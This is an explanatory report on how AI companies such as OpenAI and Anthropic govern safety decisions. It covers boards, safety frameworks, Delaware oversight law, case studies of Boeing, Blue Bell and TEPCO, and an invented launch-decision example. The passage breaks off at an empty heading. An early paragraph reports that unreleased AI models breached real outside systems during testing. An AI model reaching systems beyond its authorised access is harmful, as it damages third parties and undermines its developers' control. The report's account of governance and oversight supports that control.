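# When boards put off safety concerns: corporate governance failures and the AI companies

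## Who decides what in an AI company

Corporate governance is the system of bodies, offices and rules through which a company makes decisions and holds people accountable for them. In the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), it also determines who can declare a model safe enough to release. The staff who test models for dangerous abilities rarely have that power. They report to executives who are also responsible for launch dates, revenue and competing with other companies, and who answer to a board of directors. Someone with authority can therefore receive a valid warning and still put off dealing with it until after the launch.

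Such warnings now concern real models as well as hypothetical ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then said that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

### The board of directors

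A board is a small group of people with the highest authority in a company's management. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the default arrangement, in which the directors choose and oversee the company's leaders, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Stockholders normally elect the directors.

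The board keeps a few decisions for itself, such as appointing or dismissing the chief executive, approving the budget, issuing shares and agreeing to a merger. It delegates most of the rest to the chief executive. It also hands some of its work to committees of a few directors, commonly one for the accounts, one for executive pay and one for finding new directors. A company may add a committee for safety.

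Boards of large American companies commonly hold four to ten scheduled meetings a year, often timed to the quarterly results. Committees meet in between, and the chair can call a special meeting when something cannot wait. The regular schedule is slow by the standards of AI development, where a model can go from its first worrying test to its launch between two quarterly meetings.

Most directors are also part-timers. They have other jobs, they do not attend the meetings where staff argue over test results, and they have few or no staff of their own. What they know comes largely from papers that management writes and sends out shortly before each meeting. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic, allows directors to rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, and it would be hard to run a large company otherwise. But it follows that a board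 will usually learn of a failed safety test only if an executive puts it in the papers, a director asks the right question, or someone goes around the executives. (Directors also have a legal oversight duty to set up a reporting system and respond to what it shows.)

### How OpenAI and Anthropic depart from the default

Both companies are public benefit corporations, meaning for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. They differ in who chooses the directors.

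OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Most of the Foundation's directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the Group's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. His committee oversees safety across the whole organisation and may halt releases. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker,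 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces the design to a gap in the public benefit form, which lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. NDTV Profit noted from the company's prospectus that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei; it would have to act through the directors it elects. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including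 the election of the other three directors. Public investors have been able to buy ordinary shares, with one vote each, since the company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing raised 81.3 billion dollars, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

### Executives and safety staff

The chief executive runs the company and answers to the board for all of it. The chief technology officer is responsible for building the product and leads the engineers who build it. In an AI company, other executives may share that job; OpenAI, for instance, has a chief research officer and a chief scientist. The general counsel is the company's senior lawyer and advises on what the law and the company's own published promises require. A chief compliance officer checks that staff follow both. The chief information security officer protects the company's systems.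 In an AI company, these include the model weights, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could copy these files.

The safety team tests models for dangerous abilities, designs safeguards and tries to break them. Some of its members may also advise on whether to launch, but they usually don't have the authority to decide.

Reporting lines vary between companies. The technology chief and the general counsel commonly report to the chief executive, and the compliance officer commonly reports to the general counsel or the chief executive, often with a second line to a board committee. The security chief often reports to the technology or information chief, and the safety team often reports to whoever leads research or engineering. So several of the people most likely to find a problem work for someone responsible for delivering a product.

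AI companies publish little about who their safety staff report to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the security chief, the compliance officer and the general counsel among those who may propose changes to it, but doesn't say who any of them report to. One reporting line became public in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left the company. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that the safety department would now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger of safety with research by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. That is a real advantage if it happens, but the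 merger also puts safety staff under someone who is responsible for research as well.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the gravest risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In its basic form, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Setting the condition in advance is supposed to spare the company an argument about standards in the week of a launch.

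OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to such harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

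The decision procedure matters more here than the thresholds. A staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary.

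OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, keeps the same bodies, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. Since version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has had to write risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports contain the company's estimate of the risk and its reasons for continuing. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, it needs the approval of both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is less clear from the outside whether ordinary releases need such approval. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar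 at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

### From a test result to a release decision: an invented example

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, plans to launch a model, Lark 4, on 30 June. Larkfield's procedure is a simplified version of OpenAI's 2025 framework.

On 1 June an automated test shows that Lark 4 can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended computer networks. The score is above the warning level Larkfield set in advance. The testers put the result in a capabilities report and send it to the company's advisory group. The group could ask for a deeper study by outside experts, but it finds the evidence strong enough to treat the model as having High capability in cyberattacks. Larkfield must now show that its safeguards are sufficient.

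On 12 June the safety team delivers a second document, the safeguards report. Lark 4 refuses most requests for help with an attack. The monitoring system, which is meant to catch users who get past the refusals, misses one simulated attack in five. Engineers need six weeks to repair it.

On 18 June the advisory group recommends postponing the general launch until the repair is complete and, in the meantime, offering the model only to customers whose identity and purpose Larkfield has checked. The head of safety asks the chief executive to decide before 30 June.

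The chief executive consults the technology chief, who cannot shorten the six weeks, and the general counsel, who points out that customers and regulators have read Larkfield's published framework. Meanwhile a competitor releases a similar model. The chief executive approves the general launch for 30 June, with the repair to follow. At its regular meeting on 20 July, the board's safety committee reads in a two-page summary that Lark 4 has launched and that "monitoring improvements are under way".

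Under rules like OpenAI's, Larkfield's chief executive had the authority to make the final decision and accept any remaining risk. It is doubtful that the decision itself complied with those rules, because they forbid deployment of a High-capability model until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and the advisory group had found that they did not. The competitor's launch does not resolve this doubt, because the chief executive met none of the conditions OpenAI sets for lowering its requirements in response to a less careful rival. The company must rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and still keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

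### Escalation, deferral and urgent requests

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority because the people handling it cannot or will not resolve it. The testers' report of 1 June was routine, since every such report goes to the advisory group under the procedure. If the head of safety had taken the monitoring problem to the board's committee after the chief executive's decision, that would have been escalation.

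Deferral means leaving a known safety concern unresolved while the activity it concerns goes ahead. If Larkfield had moved the launch to August, the repair would have taken just as long, but it would not have been deferral, because no member of the public would have used the model in the meantime. Launching with a promise to fix the problem by a later date is still deferral.

An urgent request is one in which safety staff ask for a decision before a fixed event, such as a test, a launch or a training run. Because the event goes ahead unless someone stops it, not replying has the same effect as refusing. The head of safety at Larkfield made an urgent request, and the launch would have gone ahead if the chief executive had not replied by 30 June.

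Neither company's published channels fit this kind of request neatly. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three for staff: an emergency system for incidents of potentially harmful use, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the safety framework. A request to delay a launch by six weeks could perhaps go through any of them, though it is not quite an incident, a suggestion or (yet) a breach. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, but the problem at Larkfield was not developing and was urgent only because of the launch date.

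### Four ways a concern can fail at the board

Larkfield's committee learned that improvements were under way, but it never learned that one attack in five got through or that the advisory group had recommended against a general launch. In a case like this, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the summary, with directors who had never asked to see the group's recommendations, or with both.

Suppose the committee had met on 25 June with the full safeguards report, questioned the chief executive and the head of safety, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. It would have heard the concern and rejected it. The directors might have been badly wrong, but they would have made a decision based on the evidence, for reasons that the minutes could record and others could later challenge. Rejecting some warnings is part of a board's job.

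A committee could also hear the concern on 25 June, find it serious, and ask for a further paper in time for its July meeting. If nobody moves the launch date, the committee has put off the concern. This case is the hardest to judge, because a careful director would also ask for more information. The test is whether the launch went ahead while the directors were waiting. If it did, the outcome for users was the same as if the committee had rejected the concern, but no director had to defend a rejection.

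Finally, the committee might order a delay and fail to get it. The chief executive might dispute its authority, the launch might already have happened, or investors and employees might side with the chief executive so strongly that the directors give way. In each of these cases, the board would have the information and the will to act, but not enough power in practice.

A single concern can go through more than one of these. For example, managers may hold it back until a week before the launch, and the board may then postpone it for lack of time. All four look much alike from outside the company, because in each the model goes on sale with the problem unsolved. Outsiders need dated board papers, minutes or testimony to tell them apart, and these seldom become public without a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, made the general point to Stokel-Walker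 that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to disclose so little.

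## When putting off a safety concern is a governance failure

A board that postpones a safety concern has not necessarily failed. Large engineering companies produce many concerns, some of them mistaken, and directors who stopped work for every one would never launch anything. The charge of failure rests on four premises:

1. The concern was credible on what people knew at the time.
2. It reached people able to act, or should have reached them.
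3. A proportionate measure was available.
4. Those people put the concern off without a reason, an interim safeguard or a date for review.

Whether harm followed does not determine if putting off a safety concern was a governance failure. A company can launch a model with a serious fault, suffer no consequences and still have governed itself badly.

### Objections to the charge

Hindsight most distorts judgements of how credible a concern was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. People he told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than people he didn't tell. Something similar happens after an accident, when investigators find the one memo that predicted it and overlook the many that predicted something else. Safety staff also make mistakes. A test may overstate what a model can do in real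 use, and people whose job is to look for danger may get less blame for a false alarm than for missing a real danger.

The best protection against hindsight is to judge the warning from documents dated before the event, and to ask what evidence supported it. At Larkfield, the fictional company whose monitoring system missed one simulated attack in five, the warning was based on a measurement that someone else could repeat. General unease about the model would have counted for less. A concern can be credible even if the event it describes is unlikely. An executive who thinks the safety team is probably wrong may still need to address a one-in-fifty chance of disaster before launch.

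The words "should have reached them" stop executives from escaping the charge by never asking. But they can be read too broadly. If directors should have known whatever any employee knew, every accident would be a failure of the board. It is fairer to limit the requirement to the risks most central to the business, and to ask whether staff had a regular way to raise them. If they had a good one and a manager hid a test result, the failure lies mainly with the manager.

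Delaying a model also hurts people who would have benefited from it, and a less careful competitor may win customers in the meantime. Sometimes no available measure would have worked. These are good objections to stopping everything on thin evidence, but an executive who accepts them should still consider smaller measures, such as the Larkfield advisory group's proposal to sell the model only to verified customers for six weeks.

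Almost everyone who puts off a safety concern has a reason, so a reason alone should not rule out a governance failure. It is more useful to consider the reason, the safeguard and the review date together. Postponement is ordinary management when all three are present and neglect when none are. When managers offer only a reason, the judgment depends on how good it is and how large the possible harm is. The paperwork is evidence about the decision, but it can mislead. A company could write down all three for show, let the review date pass and set another, while a chief executive who correctly judges a risk to be small may write nothing down.

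### What Delaware law requires

A critic who established all four premises would have a strong case that a company had governed itself badly, but would usually still lose in court, because Delaware law requires much less of directors.

Courts start from the business judgment rule. When directors have made a decision, courts presume that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. A stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the outcome or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the judge will not consider whether the decision was wise. The usual justification is that judges are no better than directors at running companies, and that directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would take too few risks. The rule also protects directors from being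 judged in hindsight, since decisions seldom reach court unless they turned out badly.

Directors seldom have to pay anything personally, even for gross negligence. Miller, in *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan*, explains that Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company's charter to remove directors' personal liability for breaching their duty of care. The charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty or acts in bad faith. Most large companies have a charter clause that removes this liability, so a stockholder who wants damages generally has to show disloyalty or bad faith.

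The oversight duty covers cases in which directors made no decision. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a health care company that had paid about $250 million because of allegedly illegal payments to doctors. The stockholders complained that the directors had failed to notice the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate reporting system.

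The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid 50 million dollars in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. Under the opinion, as quoted by the Delaware law firm Morris James, directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". In either case, Compliance Week noted, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had procedures, which an employee had not followed.

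A board may breach its duty of oversight if it has no means of hearing about safety concerns, or if it sees a red flag and knowingly does nothing. But a board that reads the warning, discusses it and orders another study has made a decision. The business judgment rule will usually protect that decision, even if the company launches the product before the study is finished.

Plaintiffs face procedural obstacles as well:

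- The claim belongs to the company, so its directors normally decide whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call a derivative suit, must first show that at least half of the directors could not consider the matter impartially.
- The stockholder must show this with specific facts in the complaint, before getting access to witnesses or internal emails. The main source is a request to inspect the company's records. Delaware amended its law in 2025 so that these requests reach little beyond minutes and other formal board papers.
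- The facts must point to bad faith, because carelessness is not enough.
- If the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company and not to the people the product harmed.

Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats a common description of the oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

Stockholders overcame these obstacles in two cases about product safety. One involved Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning, began in its plants. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and shut down production (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

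Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected Blue Bell's records and sued in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to VanHofwegen, he alleged that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that none appeared in the minutes of that year's board meetings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. It thought he was complaining that the company's reporting system worked badly, when he needed to show that the board had no such system.

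The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court noted that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell had nominally followed federal food safety rules, but this did not show that the directors themselves monitored food safety. The court required a board to at least "make a good faith effort—i.e., try", as quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies the Standards for Director Oversight Liability*. The parties later settled for a reported $60 million.

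The Boeing case involved both ways of breaching the duty. Two 737 MAX aircraft with faulty flight-control software crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. According to the D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the board set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and then ignored red flags before the second. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors relied on whatever managers chose to report.

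The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the plaintiffs had not shown that the board was incapable of deciding objectively whether to sue those officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The Court of Chancery confirmed in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe an oversight duty too. The Boeing directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, JD Supra reported. Their insurers paid it, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing.

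Neither case went to trial. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the complaint's specific allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. The rulings therefore establish what a stockholder must allege, and nobody proved that a Blue Bell or Boeing director acted in bad faith.

Both boards were also accused of an unusually basic failure. Lawyers responded with practical advice. For example, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) urged boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show stockholders. A board that follows this advice is much harder to sue, but not necessarily better informed. Larkfield's safety committee, which met regularly and received a written summary, would probably satisfy a Delaware court even though the summary left out the most important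 fact.

### TEPCO: a warning that executives sent for further study

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is a harder case because one of its senior executives heard the warning in detail and asked for more research. TEPCO ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down in March 2011.

In a 2002 long-term assessment of earthquakes off Japan's Pacific coast, a government research body estimated about a 20% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake with a large tsunami within 30 years, somewhere in a wide area that included the sea off Fukushima. This summary comes from 緑の党グリーンズジャパン's *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by Japan's Green party in support of the shareholders who later sued.

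The assessment had known weaknesses. The Tokyo High Court's judgment, published on the Courts in Japan website, records that disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected to the assessment before its publication. They thought the evidence was too limited to decide whether anyone should spend heavily on defences. In 2003 the research body rated the reliability of its location and probability estimates C, on a scale from A (high) to D (low).

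TEPCO's top managers had a first chance to ask about the tsunami risk on 16 February 2008, at one of the roughly monthly meetings that the president and chairman attended. One slide included a proposal to raise the assumed tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7, with a warning that a detailed calculation might raise it further. It also listed possible protections, including spare pump motors and better seals around doors and pipe openings. The minutes record no instructions on the item. The executives later denied that anyone had explained the slide to them. The High Court concluded that someone had, but only as advance notice, and that those present approved nothing.

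On 10 June the company's civil engineers presented the detailed result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. Using the 2002 assessment, they had calculated a tsunami of up to 15.707 metres at the southern side of the site. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above the reference sea level. Keeping the water out would require a wall about 10 metres high on top of that ground, or a wall of about 3 metres combined with an offshore breakwater.

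The meeting lasted more than an hour and a half, and Muto asked how reliable the calculation was. An engineer answered that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, but that the view could not be ruled out scientifically and TEPCO would have to adopt it to pass a regulatory review. The briefing papers showed that opinion was divided. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had on average given a weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they would not happen off Fukushima. Two other nuclear operators were already preparing on the basis of the assessment, while a third planned to ask experts about leaving it out of its main safety case. Muto requested more work on the hazard analysis, permits for a breakwater and protecting equipment, but did not decide whether to build anything.

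In July 2008 he chose to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question. TEPCO was still waiting to act on the assessment when the earthquake came. The magnitude 9.0 quake sent waves of up to 14 metres that swamped the reactors' cooling systems, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*.

#### Two courts, opposite results

On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (Courts in Japan, 2022). The sum covered 7.0834 trillion yen in compensation to victims, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and storage of the waste, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water. *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (AFP, 2025) noted that the award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit.

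The district judges found that the executives should have ordered prompt protection against a tsunami. Making the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and operators had already done this in parts of Fukushima Daiichi and at other plants. The judges also found that a fifth executive had failed in his duty, but they did not make him pay because his failure dated only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late for new measures to prevent the accident.

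The High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. It accepted that nuclear operators have a responsibility to society to prevent severe accidents, but held that directors had a legal duty to build defences only if they could foresee a dangerous tsunami clearly enough. It weighed the scale of a possible disaster against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity. Hamabe writes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the judges rejected the assessment's predictive value because the seismology was uncertain and the government's own disaster planners had not adopted it. Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, on criminal negligence charges, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

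Takekuro had defended himself at his trial by saying, "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure." Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that nobody can reliably predict earthquakes even now. He said in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that, under the High Court's reasoning, nobody could ever be liable for neglecting such risks. Hamabe, a law professor, argues that the executives sought out other expert opinions to justify delay and save money. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, and no ruling had been reported by December 2026.

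#### Was it a governance failure?

The warning clearly reached someone able to act. The courts disagreed mainly about whether it was credible, and that disagreement is reasonable. The engineers calculated the figure of 15.7 metres by assuming a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, much smaller than the one that came. The figure looks prescient now because it is so close to the height of the real wave.

It is also uncertain whether a sea wall, the most obvious measure, would have worked. Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state of responsibility in 2022, reasoning that a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one. The Osaka District Court followed that ruling in September 2026 but ordered TEPCO to compensate some evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The Supreme Court's reasoning is weaker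 for watertight doors and rooms, which protect equipment after water has reached the site.

Muto had reason to consult the engineering society, since the experts were divided. The weakest part of the decision was the lack of protection in the meantime. The February slide had listed sealing doors and openings as a measure to look into, though for a much lower wave, and that work would have been useful whatever the society concluded. So TEPCO may have governed itself badly even if the High Court was right that its executives owed no damages.

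Shareholders who go to court before an accident may do no better. Investors in another utility, Hokuriku Electric, asked a Japanese court to stop the company's directors from restarting the Shika nuclear plant. The court refused, according to a judgment published by Courts in Japan.

### AI risks that no law covers

The companies in *Caremark*, *Marchand* and the Boeing case were subject to detailed laws on health care payments, food and aircraft, respectively. But an AI model may have a dangerous ability that no statute mentions, and no Delaware court appears to have decided whether an AI developer's directors must monitor such an ability.

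The wording of *Stone* helps the argument that directors must monitor risks even when no law is broken, because it refers to directors who disable themselves from learning of "risks or problems requiring their attention" without limiting these to breaches of law. Hamabe also cites a view that *Marchand* extended the duty to cases in which the company broke no specific law. However, *Marchand* itself refers to a company's central "compliance risks", and other Delaware rulings are less favorable to the argument. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, and distinguished failing to monitor business risk from failing to monitor illegal conduct.

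The closest comparison is a 2022 ruling on SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the suit, partly because the stockholders had not alleged that the directors let SolarWinds break the law, and partly because they had not shown bad faith. Under these precedents, the directors of an AI company would be most likely to be held liable if they had no system at all for hearing about dangerous capabilities. Directors who heard about a lawful risk and accepted it would probably not be liable.

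New AI laws may narrow that protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty of one million dollars per violation is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The effect on directors could be larger, because the business judgment rule does not protect a decision to knowingly break the law, however profitable. A launch that breaches the company's own framework, once only a broken promise, may now violate California law, and directors who knowingly approve it would have a much weaker defence. However, the company still writes the framework and can write it loosely or amend it.

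The European Union's AI Act goes further by directly requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a Delaware company, a regulator's warning would be a red flag that the board could hardly claim it had not understood, though a European fine would not by itself make the directors liable.

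### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

People harmed by a rushed release from OpenAI Group or Anthropic cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public, even though both companies are public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires directors of such companies to balance stockholders' interests, the stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But under the same statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

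Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth two million dollars if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made a suit much easier to bring, since 2% of the company would cost billions. Winning would still be difficult, because directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Stockholders have hardly tested the right in court.

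Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, also supervise it. Both negotiated conditions before allowing the 2025 restructuring. One condition requires the Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. An attorney general who believed that OpenAI had put off a safety concern to protect revenue could therefore challenge the decision without being a stockholder.

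## How a safety concern reaches the board

A court judging an AI company's directors would start with what they knew, and most of what they know reaches them through other people. A tester finds a problem, someone writes it up, an advisory group reviews the write-up, an executive decides what to do, and a board committee receives an account of the decision. The description of the problem usually gets shorter at each step, so even if everyone acts honestly, the directors may receive a version that the tester would hardly recognise.

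### What each step can lose

A tester knows the conditions behind a result, such as how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. A model that fails today may succeed with better tools, so OpenAI treats a one-time measurement as the minimum a model can do. Some worries never become findings, because a tester who notices odd behaviour that no test covers has no score to report and may let it go in a busy week.

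Uncertainty is most easily lost in the written assessment. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and Boeing engineers prepared slides for NASA's managers about the possible damage. The title of one slide suggested that the engineers' method erred on the side of caution. Only the slide's last lines showed that the foam measured about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the pieces used in the tests. The official investigators later wrote that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

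Dissent is more likely to go unreported in the advisory group, which has to send up a single recommendation. If four members want to delay a launch and three do not, the chief executive may read only that the group recommends a delay. If one of the four changed their vote, the group would recommend going ahead, so a director would learn more from the vote count than from the recommendation.

A safety concern no longer looks urgent once an executive has decided what to do about it. At Larkfield, the invented company, engineers began the repair after the chief executive approved the urgent request for it. The directors' summary gave no deadline for action because the deadline had passed.

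The tester's name has usually been removed by then too. Leaving it out can protect a junior employee from an angry executive, but it also means a director with a question will probably ask the executive presenting the paper.

Directors need some of this filtering, because a committee that received every test result would struggle to find the few that mattered. But the missing information would fit on one page: how confident the testers are, who disagreed, the last date the board can change the outcome, and whom to call.

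### OpenAI's route

When OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern at OpenAI therefore still follows the route that Larkfield's route was modelled on. As Stokel-Walker explains, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

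The advisory group took on its present role in early 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the group. Its chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The spokesperson said rotating the leadership every year would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The framework OpenAI published that April did not name the group's members.

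Rotation helps because a permanent chair might become reluctant to question earlier approvals. But a rotating chair who will return to an ordinary job within a year may hesitate to obstruct executives who will then decide on their promotion.

The group itself does not appear to have been comparably reorganised in 2026, but the teams around it changed. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated summary of press coverage, other groups took over the work of the preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded. If the work did move, the advisory group may now receive its evidence from several teams, with no single manager responsible for presenting all of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cited Business Insider's count of twelve executives who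 had left the company that year. Departures matter because people raise many concerns informally, through a colleague who knows which executive will listen.

What reaches the board is less clear. When OpenAI announced the advisory group in December 2023, it said the group would send its reports to management and the board at the same time. The 2025 framework instead allows the Safety and Security Committee to review decisions and request information. The committee may well receive more than the published rules require, but if directors have to ask for a report, they must first know there is something to ask about. The Frontier Governance Framework does require OpenAI to present any material change in that framework to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for the purposes of European law.

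The committee has at least become better at understanding what it receives. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government.

Staff can also raise concerns outside this sequence. Under the 2025 framework, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and may raise concerns about breaches under a company policy. OpenAI also expects employee reports to be one way it detects safety incidents. A response team then judges how severe an incident is and alerts the relevant staff. This procedure is for incidents that have already occurred.

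Employees also need to know the company's safety rules and promises to report that someone has broken them. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one anonymous account from before the 2025 framework took effect.

### Anthropic's route

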